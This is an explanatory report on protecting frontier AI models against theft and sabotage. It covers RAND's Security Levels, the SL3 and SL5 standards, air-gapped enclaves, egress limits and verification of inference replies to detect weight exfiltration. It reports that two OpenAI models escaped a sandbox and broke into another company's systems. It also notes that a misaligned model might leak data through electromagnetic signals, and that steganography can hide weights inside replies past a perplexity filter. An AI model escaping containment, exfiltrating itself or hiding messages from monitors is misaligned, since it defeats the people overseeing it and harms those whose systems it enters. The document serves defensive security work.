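# Security tools for protecting frontier AI development against theft and sabotage

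## What must be protected, from whom, and how protection is graded

Frontier AI security protects the most capable AI models, and the work that goes into them, against theft and tampering. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The developers' assets attract foreign intelligence services, criminals, competitors and disloyal staff. A newer worry is the companies' own AI agents, AI models that use tools and computers to carry out multi-step tasks. Defenders rely on ordinary computer security, such as strong passwords and prompt software updates, and increasingly on tools made for AI. These include caps on how much data may leave a server, hardware that keeps a model encrypted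 while it runs, AI systems that look for flaws in a company's own software or watch how staff use their access, and signed records of where a model came from.

### Weights, know-how and integrity

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, get the most attention. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, explains that they are the product of all the costly computing, data and research that go into building a model. Estimates at the time put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to develop it, and without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The thief needs enough computers, but RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief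 also needs to know the model's architecture, the plan by which its parts connect, but may be able to infer this from the structure of the weights.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make models better, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning data, or a trick for running a finished model more cheaply. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. A stolen weight file gives the thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every later generation of models the thief builds, provided they have the computers, data and engineers to use it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains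 a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before publication could have made all their later models much more usable.

The third asset is integrity, meaning that a model, its training and its safeguards are what the developer believes them to be. Sabotage is deliberate tampering, such as planting training examples, altering a line of code or secretly switching off a monitor.

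Theft and sabotage call for different tools because they leave different traces. Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation's systems, requires moving data outward. A frontier model occupies terabytes, so a defender can monitor outbound traffic and limit its rate. A defender can also ensure that the weights leave protected hardware only in encrypted form. None of this stops a saboteur, who needs to bring in only a small change, or nothing at all if they already work inside. Defending against sabotage means checking the data, code and model against what they should be, using signed histories and a second person's review of each change. Those checks don't stop theft, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A developer that discovers tampering can restore a clean earlier version, if it has kept one, but it cannot recall a stolen file.

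A single break-in can allow both theft and sabotage. In Operation Aurora, a phishing campaign that compromised trade secrets at Google and other American companies, the intruders also gained the ability to alter source code, according to press reports from 2010. Both RAND reports, however, concentrate on theft. The 2024 study excludes integrity and the poisoning of training data, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss integrity only where it affects secrecy. A company with a high RAND grade could therefore still be vulnerable to sabotage.

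### Five classes of attacker, five Security Levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including government specialists in information security, security staff at frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats. From the interviews and the literature, it compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if someone had demonstrably used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

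The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, taking over existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system altogether, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers techniques specific to AI, such as prompts that cause a model's software to execute an attacker's code. The sixth is tapping networks or reading the signals that equipment gives off. The seventh is physical access, where RAND's list includes armed break-in and military takeover. The last two are compromising a supplier and working on people through bribery, extortion or a planted job candidate. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

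RAND then sorts attackers by the capabilities they can bring to a single operation. For each class, it defines a Security Level (SL), the degree of protection that would probably stop most operations by attackers in that class.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Typical actors | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
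| Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, hacker groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
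| Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose account an outsider has taken over. Insiders share a row with crime syndicates, despite having much less money and skill, because they start with access that a syndicate must gain. RAND grouped the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, and the SL3 benchmark contains the measures needed against both. The SL2 threat model leaves insiders out, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a company at that level.

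The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. In an example from RAND's (2024) announcement of the study, an amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of discovering and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have a chance of more than 80 per cent. These figures describe one operation against an average technology company with only basic protection, and success means a real step toward the weights, which may still be several steps away. A thief who needs several steps to succeed in a row has lower odds, since three steps at 80 per cent each all succeed only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Repeated attempts improve the odds. If a single attempt had a 10 per cent chance, at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or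 about 88 per cent.

RAND generally placed a measure against an attack vector in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to crime syndicates and higher for states, so a company that considers only criminals may have overlooked them. Each level includes the ones below it. SL1 requires least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. Red teams, people or programs a company uses to attack its own systems and find weaknesses, start at SL2, and their work becomes more demanding at higher levels. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances at the most critical points and wants hardware to enforce the limits. In 2024, it judged that no one could meet SL5.

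All of this rests on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND thinks its scores may well be too low, partly because states keep most of their operations secret and partly because a state that has already built its tools can reuse them at little extra cost.

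AI has since changed what attackers can do with a given number of people. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers used an AI-powered tool called Artex, which can automate attacks and lets users target multiple organisations. RAND's definitions still apply, because they describe operations "comparable to" the work of a given number of people. But a criminal gang with strong AI tools may come to belong in a higher row of the table. The table also has no row for a developer's own AI agents. In July 2026, Conger reported in *Autonomous Threat* that two OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine the software it runs, and had broken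 into another company's systems.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights in July 2026, drawing on a workshop with twenty experts. They kept the nine categories and the five classes of attacker and arrived at 44 vectors, six of them new:

- drawing information out of somebody in conversation
- the risk from former employees
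- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

Most of the new vectors would be a poor way to steal terabytes of weights, but they work for stealing insights because a few sentences can be enough to convey one.

Very few people need to read the raw weights to do their jobs, so a company can keep them on a small number of servers behind a narrow interface. Ideas are harder to restrict because researchers must know them to work on them. One training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the heads of the people who devised it, and a thief needs only one of the three. Workshop participants said that some of the most transformative insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They had in mind ideas like the attention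 mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Outsiders can also sometimes infer a technique from a released model's outputs and speed.

The experts rated several attack vectors as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Among them were exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). These all involve a lapse by the defender and need little skill from the attacker. Participants worried most about human intelligence, which means getting secrets out of people.

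The five security levels for insights build on the levels for weights and address the same attackers. They are organised around compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. At level 2, staff informally share research only with those who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, level 4 separates the compartments by encryption, and at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. OpenAI has done something similar. When its o1 model was new, people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues cleared for the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

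Protecting ideas this way disrupts daily work more than protecting a file does. Level 4 includes strict rules on foreign travel and reviews of what staff publish. Level 5 also bans remote work on the protected insights and adds living quarters on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and compartments obstruct this. The experts mostly accepted the need for strong measures and the burden they impose, but disagreed about whether a particular organisation's secrets justified them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each company, and suggest that one might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

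### Known losses and the ratings of December 2026

In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It relied on press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of whether a determined thief could get into a developer's own servers. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, though they found security uneven across developers. No confirmed case seems to have come to light since. This is only mildly reassuring, because RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security interviewees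 said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

There is more public evidence of distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation produces an imitation, and its maker still has to pay for training, but no weights have to leave the developer's servers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, concludes that the practice gets around the defences companies have built to protect their weights. RAND's 38 attack vectors include distillation, although the experts were very unsure how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

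On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify them independently. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The ratings are easier to believe because Anthropic had conceded in an August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the required level. They are still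 an assessor's opinion, since RAND wrote its levels as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance regime.

If the ratings are right, the gap is larger than "level 3 of 5" suggests. A company at SL3 can expect to withstand criminal groups and most disloyal employees. It cannot count on stopping ordinary state operations, which have perhaps a hundred people and $10 million behind them. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 of these a year. A company slightly below SL3 cannot be confident about its own insiders either. When RAND announced its levels in May 2024, it listed seven priority measures, including giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up programmes against insider threats. None was in wide use, and RAND thought all of them were feasible within a year. Two and a half years later, companies appear to be taking longer than that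 to reach the middle of the scale.

OpenAI responded that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to the Greek outlet Protothema. Anthropic called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that needs government and industry to work together. The Financial Times report gave no indication that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US"), an Israeli account of it. Rosen recommended isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow development. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for the computers it uses to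 develop models.

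## Two published standards: Security Levels 3 and 5

A Security Level specifies which attackers a developer's defences should stop, but not what a security team should buy, build and forbid to reach that level. Two documents from 2026 list such measures. A RAND report covers level 3, and a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group, covers level 5.

Both lists build on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST calls each measure a control and groups the controls into families, such as access control or personnel security. Many controls are general instructions with blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, one requires an organisation to block all software except approved programs, but the organisation decides which programs to approve and how often to review the list. Much of the work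 of adapting the catalogue to AI is choosing the controls that matter and filling in the blanks.

### Level 3: criminals and insiders

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls adapted from the NIST catalogue to protect model weights. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, compared with 38 vectors of all kinds in its 2024 study.

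A few entries in the NIST catalogue give an idea of what such controls demand where the likely thief is a criminal or an employee:

- make two authorised people approve certain sensitive commands
- run only software that appears on an approved list
- screen people before they get access, and screen them again later
- set up an insider threat programme, with a team from several departments to handle incidents
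- prevent data from leaving, and test regularly whether it can

Banks and defence contractors already do much of this. AI developers have to apply it to the model's weights, one very large and valuable file that many programs need to read. In 2024, RAND listed priority measures for protecting weights, including keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and hardening the interfaces through which people and programs reach them. The list also included outside red teams, overlapping defences in case one fails, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated inside the hardware that processes it.

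RAND designed the 262 controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. A company starting from nothing would have to add one or two every working day. A large company will already have many of them, so the estimate is not absurd, but progress so far gives reason for caution. In *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and working towards level 3, though she stressed that this was her own impression. Eighteen months later, the Financial Times reported assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It is too early to judge the new list, because RAND published it on 25 August 2026, and a company that began that day and kept to the six-month schedule would finish in late February 2027.

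### Level 5: what takes years to prepare

The draft standard for level 5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1 (March 2026), by Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a hardware security specialist who signs only as Guy. All six belong to the SL5 Task Force, which started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that Reiner runs. About 100 people take part in the task force's technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledgements list the head of security at OpenAI, the deputy head of security at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), with a note that this does not imply their endorsement.

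The task force wants developers to have the option of operating at level 5 by 2028 or 2029, which means preparing in advance so that they could switch within six months of deciding to. The dates follow from the situation the task force mainly has in mind, in which a developer is close to automating its own AI research. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A model that can speed up the development of its successors would be worth far more to a rival state than today's models, and a state that could not steal it would have reason to sabotage it.

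For that reason the draft protects research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models, in addition to weights, and it aims for integrity and availability as well as secrecy. This closes part of the gap left by RAND's levels, which focus on weights. The draft also treats a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, but it leaves measures specific to that threat to later versions.

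The draft begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these take a long time to put in place. A developer cannot easily turn an ordinary office into a room that blocks radio signals. Chip makers must add security features before they finalise a chip's design, so a customer who asks for them after the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. Staff with access to the weights need extensive background checks, and somebody has to set up the organisation that carries them out.

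The draft contains 43 controls in ten families.

| Family | Controls | Example of what the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people approve sensitive operations on protected models |
| Configuration management | 1 | Machines with access to weights run only tested and signed software |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity to one another before exchanging data |
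| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Paired interlocking doors stop people from slipping in behind a colleague |
| Programme management | 1 | Security, legal and personnel staff run a joint insider threat programme |
| Personnel security | 3 | Every job has one of five sensitivity levels, with background checks to match |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts with chip makers specify security features |
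| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Inspectors check critical hardware for tampering, for example with X-rays |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Protected rooms contain no wireless devices, cameras or microphones |
| System and information integrity | 5 | AI chips refuse to run unsigned code |

The number is much smaller than RAND's 262 only because the draft leaves out everything a company could do later. Most of the remaining controls will come from existing US government baselines, including those for classified systems, and future versions will map them to level 5.

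The physical requirements come from the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle highly classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier against sound and radio signals, and windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Racks of computers that process protected models need their own shielding, because a spy can reconstruct data from the electromagnetic signals the equipment gives off. The shielding must weaken those signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary these signals to communicate with the outside, a risk that older rules did not need to address.

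The staff rules are modelled on government security clearances. Everybody fills in a disclosure form based on the one for US clearances. People at the two highest sensitivity levels and their referees are also interviewed. Those at the highest level repeat the screening every 13 months, accept restrictions on what they do after leaving, and are the only ones who may enter protected rooms without an escort.

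### Research on an isolated network

The largest change to daily work would be moving model development, training and internal use to a network with no connection to the outside world, an arrangement called an air gap. Several sites could share this network over encrypted links. The weights would be kept in smaller isolated zones inside the network, called weight enclaves, each in a single building.

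Work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training a model, running it, fine-tuning it or studying its internal workings, has to take place in an enclave. Nobody may write and run code interactively there. Engineers write and test a program elsewhere, then have it signed before bringing it in. An AI model that does research would run inside the enclave and send out its plans for experiments. Other machines on the isolated network would run the experiments in confined environments with few privileges, so that new code could run without a full human review. The draft also suggests that the protected model could send out only a high-level plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

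Weights would rarely move between enclaves. A hardware limit on outgoing traffic would make sending them over the network impractical, so staff would carry them on encrypted disks. The limit would be a problem for developers who train one model in several data centres at once, because the sites must constantly exchange updates. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may become infeasible. Their only suggestion, which they call speculative, is to let each site train separately for a day and then carry the accumulated updates across by hand.

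An air gap also rules out selling access to the protected model from that network. The authors think the developer could tolerate this at the stage they have in mind, because by then most of the economic value would come from the model's work on the developer's own research. Their argument is weaker for a company that needs revenue from the same model to pay for its computers.

### From a control to a product

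Restricting access to the weights is central to level 3. In a separate RAND list of security controls for AI systems, the requirement is to "Restrict access to model weights using role-based and privilege-based controls." An administrator defines roles, such as an engineer who maintains the servers that run the model, and gives each role permissions. When a person or program asks for a file, the system checks the role, allows or refuses the request, and records it. The large cloud providers include this software in their services, so a developer can buy it today. But the software can't let a researcher use the model without also being able to copy it. That requires a narrow interface that accepts questions or experiments and returns only results, which the developer must usually build to fit its own systems. Role-based controls also don't protect against a person whose job requires access,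 so the catalogue adds controls such as approval by a second person.

A level 5 control on network equipment shows how the draft builds on the catalogue. NIST tells organisations to "employ a diverse set of information technologies" for components that they choose themselves. Thiergart and colleagues specify inline network encryptors, which sit at the edge of a site and encrypt everything that leaves. A matching device at the other end decrypts it. Each link between sites must have at least two encryptors in a row, from different manufacturers. The rule copies the NSA's "Rule of Two". If each encryptor had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw that the attacker could use, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both had one would be 1 in 10,000. Two devices from one manufacturer might share a flaw, so the second might add almost no protection.

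Developers can buy commercial encryptors today, and the NSA has devised a rule for layering commercial products. It also certifies stronger encryptors, but only the government and its contractors can get them. It is unclear whether commercial encryptors are good enough against a leading state, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against such an attacker. If no one can, sites could not be safely connected to each other, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them.

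Other level 5 requirements are harder to meet. The draft calls for AI chips that control access to their own memory, so that an attacker who takes over the surrounding computer still cannot read it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and vendors do not claim that their commercial products resist physical attacks. They also found a research design that comes closer.

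| Requirement | What would satisfy it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access to weights | Access management software | On sale; the narrow interface needs custom work |
| Two encryptors on each link | Commercial network encryptors | On sale; the strongest kind only with government cooperation |
| Chips that shield their memory from the host computer | New generations of AI chips | Partly available; chip makers must adapt their designs |
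| Vetting that could expose a state's agent | A government security clearance | Companies can manage only a weaker substitute |
| Reliable detection of data crafted to corrupt a model | No known product | Open research problem |

### The nearest thing to implementation

Anthropic has done the most visible work of this kind. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 1 December 2026), the company has created tightly controlled groups of computers, or clusters, on which it can train and run the models it considers most sensitive. These should make it harder for hackers to steal the models' weights or the technology behind them. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

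This resembles the weight enclaves in the SL5 draft, since the most valuable models get their own zone and research gradually moves towards it. Mathur's account does not give the clusters a Security Level or mention an air gap. The clusters also do not seem to have raised the company above level 3, judging by the Financial Times report three days later.

In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. It moved the deadline for the first phase of its research on isolated networks from mid-May to the end of September, because it preferred to use the resources to improve its overall security. It still planned to complete the phase and hoped this would give it a clearer view. Restricted clusters may be a compromise, since they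 add protection where theft would do the most damage and leave much of the company's research connected for now.

### Whether anyone can reach level 5

Some of the experts behind RAND's 2024 study thought that no defence could stop a top-priority state operation, and there are good reasons to agree. A model's weights must be unencrypted while a chip computes with them, so a physical target always remains. Governments use clearances and secure rooms too, and still lose secrets, as the suspected Chinese intrusion into networks used by the CIA and FBI suggests. A company that agrees to level 5 in principle may also drop the most burdensome parts, such as the air gap or the rules for suppliers, which provide much of the protection.

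The level 5 draft aims for defences that could "plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, and Thiergart does not claim that they would make theft impossible. In her 2025 talk she called the task "really, really hard" and thought that the effort was about three years late, but she argued that developers could at least make attacks far more expensive. She also said that no specification could indefinitely contain AI systems much more capable than people, but that strong containment would allow time to find better solutions. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues suspect that companies may need the government's help to vet their staff, and they concede that existing methods for detecting hostile data fail against sophisticated attackers.

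RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes level 5 buildings that only run finished models. Their systems would be divided into strictly separated parts, connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in one direction only. RAND thinks companies could build such centres today with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged level 5 out of reach for everyone. The centres would have limited connectivity, software that does not change and tight restrictions on who may enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND has published a strategy, but detailed design and prototypes are still to come.

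The case for level 5 is much stronger for running a finished model than for research, because researchers constantly change their software, which makes it harder to check. A developer could protect a model for government use at level 5 long before it could give the same protection to the people and computers creating the next model. Yet the SL5 draft is mainly about protecting research.

Isolated networks may also not be practical soon enough. Anthropic's scepticism in May 2026 covered a period ending around May 2028, and the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so the two may not disagree much about when such networks will be practical. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that without a change of course, level 5 will probably arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommends only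 RAND's level 4 for the industry, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, who also pointed out that the company had not committed itself to meeting that standard.

### Checklists and real attacks

A developer that meets every requirement might still be vulnerable to theft. An auditor can confirm that an insider threat team exists, but it is much harder to judge whether the team would notice a patient spy. Attackers also look for combinations that no single requirement covers. In an example from the SL5 draft, an attacker who controls the computer around an AI chip might run several approved operations in an order that leaks data, and checking each operation separately would not reveal the leak. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to verify whole sequences of operations, or to permit only larger blocks of code that they have checked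 as a unit.

RAND offers its levels only as guidance, but it ties controls to specific attack vectors, so a company can at least ask which attack a missing control would let through. RAND's 2024 priorities also include outside red teams, which would test whether the defences work in practice. The SL5 draft keeps NIST's requirement for regular tests that try to get data out, and it tells developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Thiergart suggested that US intelligence agencies could test the companies' defences by attacking them, which would be closer to the real threat than a commercial red team.

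The draft is weaker on who decides that a building is secure enough. A government agency normally approves rooms for classified work, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the building. The draft lists as an open question whether self-certification offers meaningful assurance. The concern is fair, since the same officer may be under pressure to get a new data centre into use. No red team can settle the matter yet either, because nobody can assemble a complete level 5 system while suitable chips and detection tools are missing.

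### The cost to research

Thiergart and colleagues describe some of their requirements as "significant departures" from current practice. Researchers could no longer code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, and every program would have to be tested and signed before it could run there. People would work in windowless rooms without phones or video calls. Outside data would stay in a staging area until automatic filters had cleared it, and human reviewers would examine suspicious items. Developers might also have to give up training across several sites. The draft contains no estimate of how much these requirements would slow research.

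Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government clearances took too long. Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, so a citizens-only rule would exclude people the companies could not replace. Few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre in the desert. The draft's private vetting scheme and its links to protected offices in cities such as San Francisco are meant to avoid these problems. They also weaken the defence, because private vetting cannot match a government investigation and every extra site gives an attacker another place to try.

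Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. According to Mathur, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. He estimated that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry should slow down enough to proceed safely. He rejects a halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

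## Limiting and checking what leaves the servers

A company that sells access to a model cannot disconnect the machines that run it, because they have to receive questions and send answers, but it can cap how much data they send in a given time. This cap, called an egress limit, works because a frontier model's weights take up a terabyte or more, while the answer to a customer's question takes up a few kilobytes. If the only cable out of a data centre can carry 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls every computer in the building, however they got in, still needs ten days to send out a terabyte.

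### Greenblatt's proposal

The proposal comes from *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an American AI safety non-profit. Greenblatt expected that specialists already knew the general idea, and he noted that he was not a security expert.

Greenblatt asked whether a developer could cap outgoing data so tightly that a thief could never get the whole model out. That depends on how much text the model generates over its lifetime compared with the size of its weights. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter (each number in the weights). Greenblatt argued that a company would not run its best model on vastly more tokens than it was trained on, because past a certain point the money would be better spent on training a better model. Lifetime output would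 then exceed the size of the weights by a few orders of magnitude at most. A developer could further reduce the amount that leaves, since prompts only travel inwards and the model's drafts and working notes can stay in the data centre. Researchers who use the model heavily could also work next to the data centre, so that their use would not count towards the cap.

Greenblatt also wanted the cap to be physical. The outgoing cable would support only low speeds, and several independent meters would count the data passing through it. Some meters would use unusual hardware in case common hardware contained a backdoor. The developer could also regularly shuffle the internal order of the weights, which does not change the model's answers but makes it harder for a thief to combine pieces copied on different days. Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to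 get past the building's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic adopted egress limits in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a grade from its own safety policy. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures. The company's systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. In a longer report on the new measures, Anthropic called the limits a "unique, experimental control", whereas many of the others follow established practice.

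Anthropic did not give a figure for the cap in its announcement. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. The company reported that setting a limit helped immediately, because it had to work out how data was leaving its systems. It also saw the limits as preparation for a move to an air-gapped network, which it might eventually have to make to protect its weights.

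More than a year later, egress limits were still among ten controls protecting Anthropic's weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment. The others include approval by a second person and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not say which, so an outsider cannot tell whether the egress cap would delay a thief by hours or by months.

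### The replies have to go out

A developer can tightly cap most outgoing traffic, since engineers' logins and similar connections need little capacity. Capping the model's replies is harder, because a cap below what customers need would break the service.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in the blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), estimate that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day. They start from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At two bytes per token that is 500 gigabytes, of which they count half as output. They then guess that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. One commenter estimated that each large data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes a day and that the weights are also 1 to 10 terabytes, and the post's author largely agreed.

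On the lower figures, a busy service sends out as much data each day as its model's weights contain, or 365 times as much in a year. That is within Greenblatt's range, but a cap high enough to allow this traffic would, on its own, only delay the theft of the weights by about a day.

If a thief took over the whole connection, customers would stop getting answers and somebody would notice within hours. The spare capacity kept for busy periods is easier to use, but a sudden rise in traffic is also easy to spot. A careful thief would hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking replies, a practice called steganography. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes having a language model score how surprising each outgoing message is and flag the strangest. This catches gibberish, but a thief who keeps the text natural can get past it.

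### Repeating a sample of the replies

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) devised a much stricter test in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get almost exactly the same reply. If a thief has altered the reply, it will differ from the recalculated one.

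The check has five steps:

1. The gateway between the servers and the customers logs every prompt, reply and seed, with the version of the model and code that produced the reply.
2. A separate verification server picks logged replies at random.
3. It feeds the prompt and the whole reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position. Writing the reply afresh would work badly, because after one different token the rest of the text would go its own way.
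4. Using the seed, it recreates the random draw at each position and estimates how likely the logged token was, allowing for small numerical differences between machines.
5. It labels each token safe, suspicious or dangerous, and the security team looks into large discrepancies.

The numerical differences arise because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on factors such as how many requests a chip is handling at once. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model outputs.

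A token counts as safe if it is plausible given the seed and this noise. An implausible token is suspicious if it is among the model's top candidates for that position, and dangerous otherwise. Rinberg and colleagues added the top-candidate check because their likelihood score can misjudge honest tokens. With the largest model they tested, about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens got the worst possible score.

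### How much can still get through

Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game to find out what a clever thief could still achieve. The thief controls the server that runs the model and receives the seed and a long random string that stands in for the weights. The thief writes a reply, and a checking program called the warden compares it with the seed. If the warden flags the reply, the thief loses. Otherwise, an accomplice outside tries to reconstruct the whole string from the reply. The warden is secure if it rarely flags honest replies and if no thief and accomplice can do noticeably better than guessing.

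The main proof shows that the thief can send information only through the choices the warden leaves open. If the warden would accept only one token at some position, the thief can send nothing there. If it would accept two, the thief can send one bit, and if it would accept four, two bits. Without any check, a token could carry about 16 bits.

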